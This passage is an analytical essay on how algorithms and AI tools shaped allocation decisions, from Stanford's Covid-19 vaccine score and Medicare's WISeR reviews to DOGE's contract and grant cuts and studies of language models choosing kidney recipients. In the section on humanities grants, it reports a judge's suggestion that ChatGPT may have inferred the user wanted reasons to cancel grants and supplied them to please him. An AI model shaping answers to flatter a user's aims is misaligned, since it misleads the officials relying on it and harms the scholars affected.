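Stanford's tool did not use machine learning. Ross and Brodwin describe it as a set of instructions that humans wrote and the computer carried out. The AI Incident Database tags the case as "machine learning", although its own description calls the score a rules-based formula. Karen Hao, who reported the story for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that researchers had argued about whether to call it an algorithm. Many of the hospitals she contacted used a simpler rule that usually considered only a worker's department.

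The algorithm's simplicity may have made its designers overconfident. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested that they understood every part of it and so assumed it would produce the result they intended. He thought they could have found the problem by emailing staff to ask for their age, job and level of training, and then checking who ranked first. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of bioinformatics, thought it was an honest mistake by well-meaning people who wanted data to guide them.

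The people who lost out had no chance to spot the problem either. Angela Primbas, another resident, said that residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs had no part in the decision. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* argued that age and location served as proxies for career status. Residents are nearly always young and move between units, so a rule can put senior staff first without using rank. There is no evidence that anyone chose age and location for that purpose.

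### What managers said and how staff replied

Tim Morrison, who directed the ambulatory care team, told the protesters, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work," in a video that BigDATAwire quoted. One protester shouted back that algorithms suck, and another swore at the algorithm.

Other officials sounded more contrite. A spokeswoman, Lisa Kim, accepted "complete responsibility" for errors in the "execution" of the plan, but left open whether the plan itself was wrong. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, apologised for "unintended missteps". In a message to staff on the day of the protest, the hospital's leaders said they should have acted faster to correct errors that led to "an outcome we did not anticipate", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020).

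The chief residents had sent the leaders their own letter a day earlier, on Thursday. They said the leaders had identified the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. They also said humans were responsible for overseeing such algorithms and making sure the results were fair. A neurology resident told NPR (2020) that a flawed algorithm was no excuse.

Sehgal later gave The Stanford Daily a different explanation, saying that the lists were drafts for review which, by mistake, "became published and interpreted as final". He said the hospital began correcting course on Thursday morning, but declined to say whether leaders had known of an error in the algorithm before the lists went out. The two accounts could both be partly true, since one person might have noticed the problem on Tuesday while another released the draft, and internal emails from that week would show whether that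 happened.

### What replaced the score

Some departments acted on their own. Mary Hawn, the chair of surgery, asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident who was seeing patients and give their own dose to that resident.

The hospital abandoned the score on the evening of the protest. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* quotes resident Andrea Henkel, who described a "free-for-all" in which people queued until the doses ran out. She waited 90 minutes. By Monday night the hospital had vaccinated nearly 4,000 workers who dealt with patients, including more than 600 residents and fellows.

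Administrators then asked department heads who was at highest risk. The revised plan sorted workplaces into three levels of exposure, with emergency, intensive care and Covid-19 units at the top, and still took age and existing illness into account. Division chiefs, associate chairs and education leaders decided that faculty on the original list would have to wait until all front-line residents and fellows had received the vaccine, according to Leonard. Stanford also set up a new vaccine committee, published daily figures on its progress, and promised the chief residents a place on hospital committees.

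Within days, Stanford went from a formula to first come, first served, and then to the judgment of department heads. Calabresi and Bobbitt described societies moving between such methods over much longer periods. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* gives the usual argument for using a computer, that people find it harder to rank everyone as the number of facts about each person grows. Stanford managed with fewer facts, and its department heads knew where their staff were actually working, which the score had wrong. But an outsider cannot easily check whether two department heads mean the same thing by "highest risk", whereas anyone with the formula and a staff list could have tested the score.

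UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco avoided the problem with a simpler rule. A group that included doctors, administrators and ethicists put everyone who worked in Covid-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group. A lottery gave at least one surgeon there an early appointment. Nurses and residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated. UCSF's rule also reflected a value judgment, but a nurse could easily understand it and see where it placed her.

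### Agency laundering

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham call it *agency laundering* when someone uses a technology or process to shed responsibility for their own decision. The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with an honest business's takings so that all of it looks legitimate.

In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but would rather not face its supporters. She appoints a committee of people she knows also want to abolish it. When the supporters complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision. Even if the subject deserved to go, she was wrong to prevent her colleagues from asking for her real reasons.

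Rubel and colleagues set five conditions. Someone launders their agency when:

1. they are morally responsible for some area of decisions
2. they make sure that something else, such as a committee or a program, helps cause the result
3. they present it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability
4. this obscures how far they caused the result themselves
5. they therefore fail to account properly for events they are responsible for

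Under the last condition, ordinary delegation doesn't count as laundering. Suppose another chair expects any committee to abolish the subject, but appoints a full committee because she believes in democratic government. She only has to explain why she set it up, and she can do that truthfully. To keep drivers on the road, Uber reminds them when they are close to an earnings goal. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering either, because the company has openly explained the practice.

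Laundering does not require a deliberate scheme either. In 2017, reporters found that Facebook's automated system let them aim an advertisement at people in a category called "Jew hater", and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook answered that it had "never intended or anticipated" such use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was true but still call the case laundering, because Facebook had built and profited from a system that ran with little supervision, and then directed scrutiny to the algorithm. They think a company that was merely negligent can launder whatever responsibility it had.

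### Whether Stanford's case fits

Stanford's leaders were responsible for deciding which of their staff to vaccinate first, and they relied on a score for much of that decision. Rubel and colleagues would also consider both what the leaders knew about the score's effects and what they could reasonably have found out. Beam's email test suggests that finding out would have been easy.

The hospital also presented the process as trustworthy. It announced the rollout under the headline *With guidance from faculty experts, Stanford Medicine prepares to deploy COVID-19 vaccine*. According to an email that NPR described, leaders told residents that the algorithm had put the workers at highest risk of infection first, a plausible claim that the list contradicted.

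It is less clear that anyone obscured their own part. Morrison spoke of "our algorithm", and the hospital quickly accepted responsibility in general terms. But saying that an algorithm did not work suggests that a machine broke down. Apart from the missing locations, this score followed the rules its designers wrote, and leaving the locations blank was also a human decision or oversight. Obermeyer objected to people hiding behind an error "as if the algorithm has a mind of its own".

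At first, the leaders did not adequately explain their reasons. A spokesperson would not confirm how the score worked, several members of the vaccine committee declined interviews, and NPR asked for an explanation and got none. The leaders' statement that nobody anticipated the outcome resembles Facebook's defence and fails for the same reason. The residents wanted to know why age had counted for so much, but the statement only addressed what the leaders had not intended.

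The explanations improved within a week of the protest. Leonard described the effect of age. Sehgal explained the tradeoff clearly, writing that a hospital could give more weight to people likely to become severely ill or to those caring for Covid-19 patients, and that each choice would leave a different group behind. But he wrote hypothetically, about what would happen "if one weighted" a given factor, and didn't say who had set Stanford's weights or why they preferred them.

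On this evidence, Stanford laundered its agency for several days and then partly stopped. The case looks more like Facebook's than the devious chair's, because nothing suggests that leaders designed the score to produce the list they wanted. But if the chief residents were right about Tuesday, "the algorithm didn't work" is a worse excuse, because leaders would have had three days to overrule the algorithm.

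Laundering responsibility is also different from disguising a value. A hospital can openly put age before exposure and still blame a computer for the consequences, and a manager can take full responsibility for a score without mentioning that it contains a preference. Stanford did some of both. Residents were told that age counted, but not that the score seemed to put preventing deaths ahead of preventing infections.

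### Does blaming the algorithm work?

Blaming the algorithm did not persuade Stanford's doctors. They knew which colleagues were at home and which were on the wards, so they could see that the list was wrong without understanding the score. They were also educated, organised and able to interest national newspapers. Sarah Meredith, who was waiting for a liver, had none of these advantages when comparing her place with other patients'. Patients whom Optum's score ranked too low had no reason to suspect it.

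The Stanford case may make blaming an algorithm seem to fail more often than it does. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), which takes its title from protests of this kind, notes that the known cases are the ones that made the news and says there are probably many others. If everyone affected accepted the excuse, there would have been no protest to report.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) suggests why the excuse might succeed. Once people have one explanation for a harm, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. Software makes an explanation easy to find, because a manager can call the harm a bug. If the software uses a statistical model, the manager can also say that some errors are unavoidable. That is true of the model as a whole, but it doesn't explain why anyone thought its error rate was acceptable.

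There is also reason to expect the opposite. People who think machines should not make moral decisions may be angrier when they hear that one did, because to them, blaming the algorithm is admitting wrongdoing. OneZero argued that opaque technology should never decide matters of life and death. Kaiser Permanente, another Californian hospital system, never considered using an algorithm to allocate its vaccines. Stephen Parodi, who led its pandemic response, said the decision "can't be delegated to anyone but our experts".

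Experiments can separate these reactions by changing one detail of a story at a time. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) used a story set in an emergency room. An AI system classifies a woman named Taylor as non-critical after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and she waits eight hours. Some participants read no reason for the decision, some read that she had no existing conditions, and some read that it was because she was a woman. In one ending a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, and in the other she dies of a heart attack while waiting.

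This design can show whether a sexist reason or a death changes how people assign blame, but it is less suited to showing whether they notice that somebody made a value judgment. Taylor's hospital must have decided how many false alarms it would accept to miss fewer heart attacks, but the story never mentions this. A participant could blame the hospital severely for her death and still think a better machine would simply have got the right answer.

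The same difficulty affects comparisons of computers with human officials. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* examines how people judge the legitimacy of each in allocating Covid-19 vaccines, and it describes the computer systems as applying "pre-determined" criteria. If participants prefer one to the other, that shows which they trust to apply the criteria, but not whether they realise that the criteria could have been different.

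A more direct test could use Stanford's case. Every participant would read that a hospital vaccinated a 68-year-old working from home before a 29-year-old resident working in intensive care. Half would read that a committee ranked the staff, and half that an algorithm did. Only some participants in each half would learn that the hospital had put preventing deaths ahead of preventing infections. The researchers would then ask why the resident had to wait, without suggesting answers. If people who read about the algorithm more often answered "a mistake" and less often mentioned a priority, the algorithm would have disguised the choice, even if they blamed the hospital just as much.

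That last possibility is realistic, because at Stanford the two sides disagreed about who was to blame but mostly agreed that the list was an error. It was partly an error, since the score was calculated without the residents' work locations. But if the hospital had corrected every location and kept the same weights, some older doctors would still have gone ahead of younger ones at higher risk of infection, and nobody could have called that a malfunction.

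## Government spending decided with AI tools

People who depend on government money can rarely check a decision about it as easily as Stanford's residents checked the vaccine list. In 2025 and 2026, American officials used AI tools to help decide which treatments public insurance would pay for, which hospital contracts to cancel and which research grants to end. One of these decisions depended on a payment term, and the others on a few lines of instructions to a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language.

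### Medicare's review of treatments

Private insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a service, a practice called prior authorization. Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for each service, has seldom done so. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began requiring prior authorization for more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies handle the reviews in this trial, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), as Hanson (2026) explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

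The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, fusion of neck bones, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal, and brain implants for Parkinson's disease. CMS tried to exclude procedures that are dangerous to delay, so a refusal is rarely as serious as losing a place on dialysis, but it can leave someone in pain.

The steps appear in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), the document that invited companies to take part:

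1. The doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records.
2. The company compares the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software can approve it without any human involvement.
3. Before the company refuses a request, a clinician with relevant expertise must review it.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician.
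5. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare. If Medicare denies the claim, the doctor or patient can appeal.

Doctors can skip the request altogether, but the company then reviews the bill after the treatment, which can take weeks or months.

A formal appeal is possible only at the fifth step, after someone has gone ahead with treatment that Medicare may not pay for. Patients who cannot risk having to pay the bill must rely on their doctor to keep resubmitting the request.

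### What counts as waste, and how the companies are paid

CMS defines wasteful spending as spending that could end without worsening anyone's care or health. It cites an estimate that 25 percent of American health spending is waste. Services of little or no benefit account for much less. They cost traditional Medicare between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022, according to another estimate CMS cites, while Medicare as a whole spends about $1 trillion a year.

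The companies' pay depends on a different measure, the number of requests that did not lead to a paid claim. For payment purposes, a refused request therefore counts as waste if it stays refused. Some requests stay refused because the patient never needed the treatment, but others may stay refused because the doctor's office ran out of time or the patient gave up. The savings calculation treats both kinds alike.

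CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists what goes into the payment for each refusal:

payment = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

The discount accounts for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. The payment rate is the company's share of the savings, and the quality adjustment lowers its pay if its decisions are inaccurate or slow.

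Suppose a treatment usually costs Medicare $2,000, the discount is 3 percent, and the company's share is 10 percent, a figure invented for this example. With a perfect quality score, the company earns $194 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. If an appeal overturns the refusal, the company loses the $194 but, apart from the cost of handling the case, is no worse off than if it had approved the request.

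The quality adjustment is therefore the main financial deterrent to careless refusals, but a small cut can still leave a company better off for refusing wrongly. A company that correctly refuses 1,000 such requests earns $194,000. If it also wrongly refuses 200 patients who then give up, and an audit cuts its quality adjustment to 0.9, it earns $209,520. A cut to 0.8 would reduce its pay to $186,240. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a company from the programme.

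The decision to pay companies for refusals and not for approvals is a value judgment. It gives them a financial reason to catch unnecessary treatment but no equal reason to make sure that necessary treatment goes ahead. CMS could have paid a fixed fee for each review, whatever the result. It deliberately chose to pay a share of the savings, since testing this payment method was one of the programme's stated purposes. CMS published the terms in June 2025, six months before the first review, but in a document addressed to technology companies, where a patient who had been refused an injection would have little reason to look.

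### The argument over WISeR

The old arrangement also had a financial bias. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticises WISeR but sets out the argument that paying doctors for each service encourages them to order too many. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, because of differences in both use and price. This suggests a problem, since differences in the severity of patients' wounds seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

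CMS says that WISeR leaves the coverage rules unchanged and only checks that doctors follow them. It points to the clinician's review of every refusal, its own audits, and a rule that a company can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times it refuses. It also cites an earlier trial of prior authorization for routine ambulance trips, in which emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths did not rise. The trial is good evidence that reviews can save money without harming patients, but it is weaker evidence for WISeR because CMS describes paying reviewers a share of the savings as a new approach.

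*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported that by June, doctors and patients were calling the WISeR trial "horrendous" and complaining of red tape. Democrats in Congress were asking CMS for more data, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026). Yaver pointed out that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to cut back on prior authorization.

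Much of what the public knows about the results comes from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records in March 2026 and released about 1,000 pages in September. EFF's account of the records, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait from the disclosures.

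Neither figure measures how many of the refused patients needed the treatment. The number of successful appeals wouldn't either, because an appeal requires somebody to have gone ahead without approval. A better test would be to have independent clinicians judge a random sample of refused requests that doctors never resubmitted, without knowing what the company had decided. CMS plans audits and will also watch for signs such as more surgery or more painkiller prescriptions after refusals, but it considers measuring quality separately for each kind of treatment infeasible.

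In October, EFF released letters that CMS had sent to the companies between January and March. Hanson reports that CMS used them to challenge four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The letters support the agency's case by showing that it was supervising the companies within weeks of the launch, but they also support its critics' case, because the public did not see them for at least half a year, and then only because of the lawsuit. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) argue in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that the records show a need for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government.

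Outsiders could learn the companies' incentives from WISeR's published terms, but not how the companies were acting. The programme also lets Medicare spend less without anyone announcing a cut. The decision about how much treatment to provide, which Calabresi and Bobbitt call a first-order decision, results from thousands of separate decisions about individual patients.

### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

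The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals for former members of the American armed forces. In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, started work at the VA on March 17. He had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version of an AI tool for sorting the contracts on his second day, ProPublica reported.

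The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a republished ProPublica analysis, prints the instructions. The main ones were:

| Type of contract | Instruction |
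|---|---|
| Direct patient care, such as a bedside nurse | Keep |
| Necessary consultants whose work staff could not do | Keep |
| Safety audits and maintenance of critical medical equipment | Keep |
| Services "multiple layers removed from veterans care" | Cancel |
| Services that employees could easily take over | Cancel |
| "Soft services", such as data management and healthcare technology management | Cancel |
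| Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | Cancel |

The tool used distance from the bedside as a proxy for how much a service matters to patients. The two often differ, because nurses and doctors cannot work without extensive support. The model marked internet service for cancellation on the grounds that it was several layers removed from patient care. That was a reasonable reading of its instructions, so a more capable model might well have given the same answer.

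In other cases the model made mistakes. It marked many audits for cancellation even though its instructions protected them. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, after it found none of the information it was searching for and treated the work as administrative.

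Some instructions also conflicted. Hospitals use "healthcare technology management" to mean looking after medical equipment, so the same work could fall under both "keep" and "cancel". The tool marked more than 500 contracts because employees could supposedly do the work, but the department had a hiring freeze and planned to cut about 80,000 jobs.

The instructions included a list of clarifications based on past errors, and every clarification was an instruction to cancel more contracts. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If the team had also corrected wrong recommendations to cancel, the list might have protected the internet service. By correcting only failures to cancel, the team treated keeping a wasteful contract as a worse mistake than cancelling a useful one.

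It is hard to tell how much the tool affected the final decisions. It marked more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia gave VA employees a list with those at the top. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, each only after several reviews by its own staff. ProPublica found at least two dozen of the marked contracts among the cancelled ones, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. If the tool had marked 2,000 of the 76,000 contracts at random, about 16 of the 600 cancelled ones would have been marked. Two dozen is therefore weak evidence that officials followed the tool, although the true number may be much higher, since the VA did not give Congress a full account of what it had cancelled.

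Lavingia said that people checked every cancellation and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and follow its output. But human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have enough time and information. In an internal email sent before he built the tool, staff were told to justify keeping a contract in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to respond.

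Lavingia published a version of the code online in late March and says Musk approved the release. Contractors who found it wrote to ask why they had lost work or how to avoid losing it. The code showed the tool's instructions, but not which contracts it had marked or who made the final decisions. Many VA employees could not find that out either. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that AI's role in choosing the contracts had not been disclosed. ProPublica obtained the list of marked contracts from a source and published its investigation in June 2025. Two senators then asked the department's inspector general to investigate, ProPublica reported.

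The department's spokesman called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said the VA would normally end contracts that were wasteful, duplicative, or for work it could do itself. POGO's *VA's DOGE Cuts Sting and Will Reduce Efficiency* replied that the cancelled contracts included some that promoted efficiency and others for critical medical services. The published instructions do not settle this dispute, but both sides can argue about a specific sentence in them.

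### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

DOGE employees also used ChatGPT to help select research grants for cancellation, and a lawsuit produced an unusually detailed record of how the officials chose. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) describes the cancellation of more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants in early April 2025. The grants, worth over $100 million, paid for books, archives and scholarship.

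The agency's staff first rated each grant's connection to DEI and a few other subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency, then went through grants the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

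The words "at all" set the lowest possible threshold, so even a book attacking diversity programmes would relate to DEI. ChatGPT classified a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a project recovering damaged ancient Jewish texts as related to DEI. It did the same for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, which is harder to explain.

The wording of the question is enough to explain many of the answers. It is also possible, as McMahon suggests, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Giving the same model the same descriptions with a stricter question, such as whether a project's main purpose was to promote DEI, would show how much the wording mattered.

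Asking ChatGPT a better question might not have saved many grants. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare projects whose spreadsheet entries made clear that they had no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from President Biden's term survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". The main value judgment therefore seems to have been that the previous administration's grants should end, and ChatGPT's answers made that blanket decision look like a series of individual ones.

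Very few people could see this at the time. McDonald did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, and when lawyers later showed him some of ChatGPT's reasons, he said they did not make sense. DOGE employees drafted the notices and sent them over his name. At least one version told scholars that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI or AI, whereas at Stanford a manager had blamed the algorithm.

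The method became public because the plaintiffs, who included scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, could legally demand documents. The government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record, but none explained how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered it to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheets with ChatGPT's answers. She concluded that its first search had not been in good faith. This is stronger evidence of concealment than exists for the liver score or the Optum algorithm, although it does not show who decided to leave the documents out.

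On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on the use of AI, so officials who had picked the same grants by hand for the same reasons would presumably have lost too. According to RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, she ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately.

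### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government work. He promised it would make them free of corruption. The idea has some appeal in a country where people distrust the officials who choose the winners, because software doesn't take bribes. But somebody still has to write the criteria for awarding a contract before any bids arrive.

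Suppose two companies bid to supply a hospital with dialysis machines. Company A asks for €1 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €1.2 million and scores 90. Company A gets 100 points for price because its bid is the lowest, and company B gets 83 because its bid is 20 percent higher.

| Weight on price | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 88 | 85 | A |
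| 50 percent | 80 | 87 | B |

The program can do the same arithmetic correctly in both rows. Whether the hospital gets the cheaper machines or the better ones depends on the weight, and an official who wanted company A to win could set it at 70 percent. To judge whether the tender was fair, bidders and patients would need to know who set the weight and whether they did so before seeing the bids.

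## Language models as advisers on allocation

An official who runs a tender for dialysis machines has to decide how much weight to give price, and a losing bidder can ask what that weight was. Someone who asks a language model which bid to accept gets an answer without setting any weights, but the answer still prioritises some values over others. To find out which values the answers prioritise, researchers have presented models with hypothetical patients and counted which ones they chose.

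### Choosing between two kidney patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by age, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and number of family dependants. The 14 pairs of patients came from an earlier survey of people. The patients differed in one respect in nine pairs and in at least two in the other five. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times.

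People disagreed with each other far more than each model varied in its own answers. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31 percent of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models compared, the share of answers that differed from the model's own usual choice ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A low figure does not mean that a model agreed with people, because a model that picked the less popular patient all 60 times would score zero.

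When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models mostly sided with people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They split over dependants. Most people gave the kidney to the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 agreed with people when nothing else differed, but not when age or drinking differed too. One pair consisted of a 32-year-old with two dependants and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank:

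| Model | Share of answers choosing the 32-year-old with dependants |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% |

A hospital that followed Gemini 2.0 Flash's advice would almost always have saved the 32-year-old, while one that followed GPT-4o's would always have saved the 18-year-old. Both choices have precedents, since the Seattle committee counted dependants and the American kidney formula ignores them. But neither hospital would have decided for itself whether dependants should count.

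In a second test, the researchers made eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). Each model compared every profile with every other, as 289 people had done. People put age first, but might still pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking ahead of age. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the rest of the profile, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. A scoring formula would do this only if it weighted one factor so heavily that the others combined could never outweigh it.

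Models and people agreed almost completely when one patient had the advantage on every criterion. They disagreed on pairs known to divide people, where most models often picked the patient most people had not. The models gave relatively more weight to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after surgery, while people gave more to the time a patient had already waited. The American kidney committee had spent a decade on much the same disagreement.

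Dickerson and colleagues also offered the option of flipping a coin. People chose it across most of the pairs of patients, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

### Training models on people's choices

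The researchers then tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs. The researchers trained four openly available models on each person's first 30 answers and tested how well the models predicted the last ten.

| Model | Correct before | Correct after | With a coin option, before | With a coin option, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
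| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

Before the training, the models did little better than guessing between two patients. Afterwards, they favoured lighter drinkers and patients with more dependants about as often as people did. They also began to choose a coin flip, which none of them had done before. But in more than 60 percent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient, and the models missed over three-quarters of the cases in which the person had flipped.

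"Correct" means only that a model matched what a particular person chose. A decision tree, a chart of simple questions about the patients, did about as well as the best language model. The tree was correct 77.6 percent of the time without the coin and 64.4 percent with it. It has an advantage for a hospital that wants to follow the views of a known group, because anyone can read it and see where dependants affect the result.

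All nine models in the main tests date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The particular splits over dependants and drinking may therefore have changed.

### Whether a patient's own behaviour should count

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested newer models and found almost the opposite attitude to chance. It covered 12 models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemma 4, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. Eight of them came out in 2026, though stronger models have appeared since. The study tested seven of the 12 both with and without a setting that makes the model reason at length before answering, for a total of 19 configurations.

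In the first part, two patients needed a kidney and were alike except that patient B smoked, drank heavily, abused drugs or ate badly, and patient A got the kidney for that reason. The models then rated how far B was responsible for the behaviour, for the illness and for not getting the kidney. In the second part, B had given up the habit, and a doctor expected B to recover as well and live as long as A. The models had to choose A, choose B or decide at random, and then say how fair it would be to decide by B's past behaviour. Researchers had previously asked people the same questions.

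| Statement about patient B | Scale | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the behaviour | 1 to 5 | 4.43 | 4.42 |
| Responsible for the illness | 1 to 5 | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Responsible for not getting the kidney | 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| It would be unfair to decide by the behaviour | 1 to 7 | 5.61 | 3.90 |
| It is B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 1 to 7 | 2.90 | 4.84 |

Models and people judged responsibility for the behaviour almost identically. But 67.6 percent of people then gave the kidney to A, while the models decided randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which chose A nearly every time, and GPT-5.4 mini, which chose B in about a fifth of trials. Only 3.2 percent of people chose B.

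Hosseini and colleagues call this a gap between judgment and consequence, but it isn't necessarily the failure to follow through that the name suggests. Someone can consistently think that a man is to blame for smoking and that doctors should not let him die for it. The American kidney formula does not include past smoking either. In their argument about liver disease, Trivedi and Heaton leaned toward giving responsibility weight in allocation. The survey shows which view is more popular among its mostly Western, educated participants, but it does not establish which view is right.

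The models also gave more weight than people did to whether B could have known that the habit was dangerous. When B could not easily have learned this, the share of model answers giving the kidney to A fell from 24.2 percent to 7.5 percent, while people's answers barely changed. Models judged a patient who had been falsely reassured much like one who had no information, and it hardly mattered whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system. A hospital that used such an adviser would in effect be more lenient to patients from places with poor health information, a policy that may be good but that the hospital would have adopted without deciding to.

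Five of the configurations gave their reasons in a separate run of 450 trials. In 279 of these, the model rated B as highly responsible and still decided randomly. In a crude keyword search, 97 percent of the explanations for these decisions both acknowledged B's responsibility and appealed to fairness. The two OpenAI models supplied only explanations written for the reader, not their internal reasoning. Still, anyone who read the explanations would have seen that the decisions involved a value judgment about fairness.

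### Why the results on chance differ

In the earlier study, the patients differed in age, dependants or drinking, which a model could treat as reasons to prefer one of them. In the later study, the doctor had declared the patients' medical prospects equal, so they differed only in blame. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models decide readily when they have what looks like a legitimate reason and fall back on chance when culpability is the only difference.

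The wording of the third option explains little of how often the models chose it. The researchers tested other phrases on five of the models, which chose the option in 79.3 percent of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5 percent for "flip a coin" and 77.8 percent for "leave it to chance". The rate fell to 59.1 percent for "decline to choose", which suggests that many answers favoured an equal chance rather than just avoiding the question.

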